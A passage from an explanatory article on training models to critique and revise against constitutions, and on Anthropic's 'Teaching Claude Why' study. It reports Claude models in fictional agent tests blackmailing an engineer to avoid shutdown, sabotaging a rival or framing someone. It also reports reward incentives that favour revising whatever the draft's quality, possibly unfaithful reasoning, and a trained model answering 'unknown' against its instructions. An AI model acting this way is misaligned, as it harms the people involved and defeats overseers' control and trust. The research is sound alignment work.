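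| Length | How far the output exceeds 512 tokens | 0 to −1 |

An LLM judge given the constitution makes the comparisons. Without the draft term, the model could earn the revision reward by writing bad drafts that are easy to improve.

The reward strongly encourages revision. If the draft has already beaten the untrained model's answer, a successful revision adds 0.6 to the reward and a failed one subtracts only 0.06. Leaving aside ties, rank and length, revising raises the expected reward as long as it succeeds more than once in eleven attempts. This may be why the trained models revised over 90 per cent of their drafts, while untrained models prompted to follow the same steps revised between 21 and 99 per cent. The trained models rarely used the option to keep a good draft, which the 2022 method lacked, but this may also be because the test prompts were chosen to be difficult.

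None of the reward terms scores the critique. The format term requires one, but the judge compares only the answers. A critique can raise the reward indirectly if it leads to a better revision, but a useless one has no drawback except its length.

Bell and colleagues trained five models and tested them on principles held back from training, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. They mainly compared the trained models with the untrained versions, which were prompted to critique and revise. Ties count as half a win.

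| Model | Win rate, all prompts | Win rate, both revised | Prompts where both revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 55.0% ± 5.5 | 271 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 58.6% ± 10.7 | 70 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.2% | 64.6% ± 7.1 | 158 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 76.9% ± 3.6 | 469 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.9% ± 3.9 | 289 |

The third column better shows whether the models learned to revise well or merely to revise often. Mistral and Tulu kept nearly all of their advantage when both versions revised. The larger Olmo model lost most of its advantage, and neither Olmo result clearly differs from an even split. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts on which an untrained model revises may be unusual.

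Length could also have influenced the judge, since the trained models' final answers were about twice as long on average. In comparisons where the trained model's answer was no longer than the other answer, Tulu still won 76 per cent and Mistral 73 per cent, but the smaller Olmo model won only 45 per cent, with a margin of 12 points.

A separate measure counts violations of individual principles. Compared with prompted critique and revision, training reduced the violation rate by 2.7 to 5.4 percentage points in four of the models and made no clear difference in Qwen. The judge's taste in overall style affects these averages less, but the same judge produced them.

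### Checking the judge

Bell and colleagues recruited 162 people to make some of the same comparisons. The judge agreed with the majority of people 97 per cent of the time when the trained model's answer was compared with one from an untrained model that had only the principles in its prompt. Agreement fell to 61 per cent when the comparison was with prompted critique and revision. That figure comes from only 28 prompts, and people often disagreed with each other about these answers too.

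On those 28 prompts, the majority favoured the trained model 77 per cent of the time and the judge favoured it 84 per cent. Two graders choosing independently at those rates, with no ties, would agree on about 68 per cent of prompts. So the human votes support the finding that the trained model usually wins, but this small sample gives no evidence that the judge can tell which of the trained model's answers are better.

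The judge looked even less reliable on legal ethics, and Bell and colleagues left those results out of their main comparison. The trained Qwen beat its prompted version in only 12 per cent of comparisons with 12 legal principles, and in 47 per cent with the full list of 53. Human raters preferred the trained model's legal answers, but they were rating a model other than Qwen. The published results don't show whether the judge was wrong or the training made Qwen much worse on those 12 principles.

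### Does the trained model follow the principles it discusses?

The results on the test of social bias are more troubling, because marking its answers right or wrong doesn't require a judge. Some of its questions give too little information to single anyone out, so the right answer is "unknown", while others give enough information to answer. One constitution told the model to base its answers on the context and to answer "unknown" only when the context was insufficient. Under that constitution, accuracy on the questions with enough information fell from 48.8 per cent before Reflect-Reasoning training to 5.4 per cent after it.

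Bell and colleagues explain that the trained model answered "unknown" more often. It did so even under the opposite constitution, which told it to choose people by stereotype, and answered 98 per cent of the ambiguous questions correctly there. Refusing to stereotype is the better behaviour, but the model gave nearly the same answer under opposite instructions and so broke one of them. That looks more like a habit of caution than reasoning from the principles provided. With no constitution in the prompt, accuracy on the questions with enough information fell much less, from 86.9 to 80.0 per cent.

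The written reasoning may not reveal such a habit. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that a model learns to produce highly rewarded answers unfaithful to its reasoning. One reason to investigate is that Qwen's critiques shrank from an average of 488 tokens when it was prompted to 137 after training, while its revisions grew from 655 tokens to 1,297. A short critique can still direct a long revision, but it has less room to account for everything in it. Mistral's critiques tripled in length, so the method does not shorten critiques in general.

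Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can work out a revision internally needs the critique it writes first less.

The comparison with constitutional AI is the most direct evidence of what a model learns from ordinary revisions. Bell and colleagues trained a second copy of the smaller Olmo model with one round of critique and revision, followed by DPO. The Reflect-Reasoning model had a 77 per cent win rate against this constitutional model on unseen principles, and the rate was about the same whether or not the constitutional model had the principles in its prompt. Seeing the principles seems to have done little for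 the constitutional model, as expected if it had learned a fixed way of answering. On financial principles, though, adding them to the constitutional model's prompt cut the Reflect-Reasoning model's win rate from 79 to 59 per cent, so the constitutional model could clearly use new principles in some settings.

Researchers only partly know which part of the training helps. Tulu won 64 per cent of comparisons against prompted critique and revision after imitating GPT-4.1's examples, 80 per cent after reinforcement learning with its own untrained version as the judge, and 87 per cent with the stronger judge. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on a stronger judge, though all three versions had learned from GPT-4.1 first. It would be informative to train a model on the same constitutions and revisions with the critiques deleted. If it did as well, the benefit would come from practising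 with many constitutions rather than learning to criticise.

### Putting reasons in the answers

Another way to preserve more of a principle is to have the answer explain it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on a serious failure of earlier Claude models. In fictional scenarios where they acted as autonomous agents, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's work or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22 per cent of tests.

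The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it had behaved well, but this reduced misconduct only to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers discussed the model's ethical obligations more fully, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3 per cent. Both sets of answers showed only good behaviour, but the second also gave better reasons for it.

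This supports the idea that a principle survives better when the answer states it. However, the extra instructions could have improved the answers in other ways, so the reasons may not account for all of the improvement. The reasoning here was the explanation in the visible answer, and Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the separate thinking that Claude can do before answering.

The researchers' most efficient training data came from a process that resembles constitutional revision. Claude wrote requests from users facing an ethical dilemma, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and drafted an answer to each. It then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. Training on the rewritten answers reduced the misconduct rate to about 1 per cent, with roughly a tenth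 of the data used for the earlier scenarios. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training.

That effect is much larger than any in the 2022 comparison of revisions, and it appears in the trained model's behaviour in situations quite unlike the training data. The design also avoids the averaging problem, because Claude wrote the requests to suit particular sections of the constitution. Each request therefore gives the new model some indication of which values matter in answering it, which the requests in the 2022 data did not.

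The experiment does not show that the constitution was responsible for the effect of rewriting. A control in which Claude rewrote each answer without seeing the constitution, told only to improve it, would help separate the effect of the principle from the effect of a second attempt. The researchers also did not report whether writing a critique before the rewrite would make a difference.

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution more directly, by training a model on documents that discuss it and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The model learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. Models that recalled the content more accurately also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence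 that they had learned more than the wording. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the character they could describe.

They found that some kinds of training carried over less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test, reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. In December 2026, Lindsey was more pessimistic about alignment training in general, saying that it often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

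The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted the ones that generalised best to their tests, so their successes don't represent alignment training in general. They also believe Claude 4's failures arose because nearly all of its harmlessness training was ordinary chat, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent with tools. The 2022 revisions were also ordinary chat, so a model trained on them might refuse to help a user with blackmail but still commit it when acting on its own.
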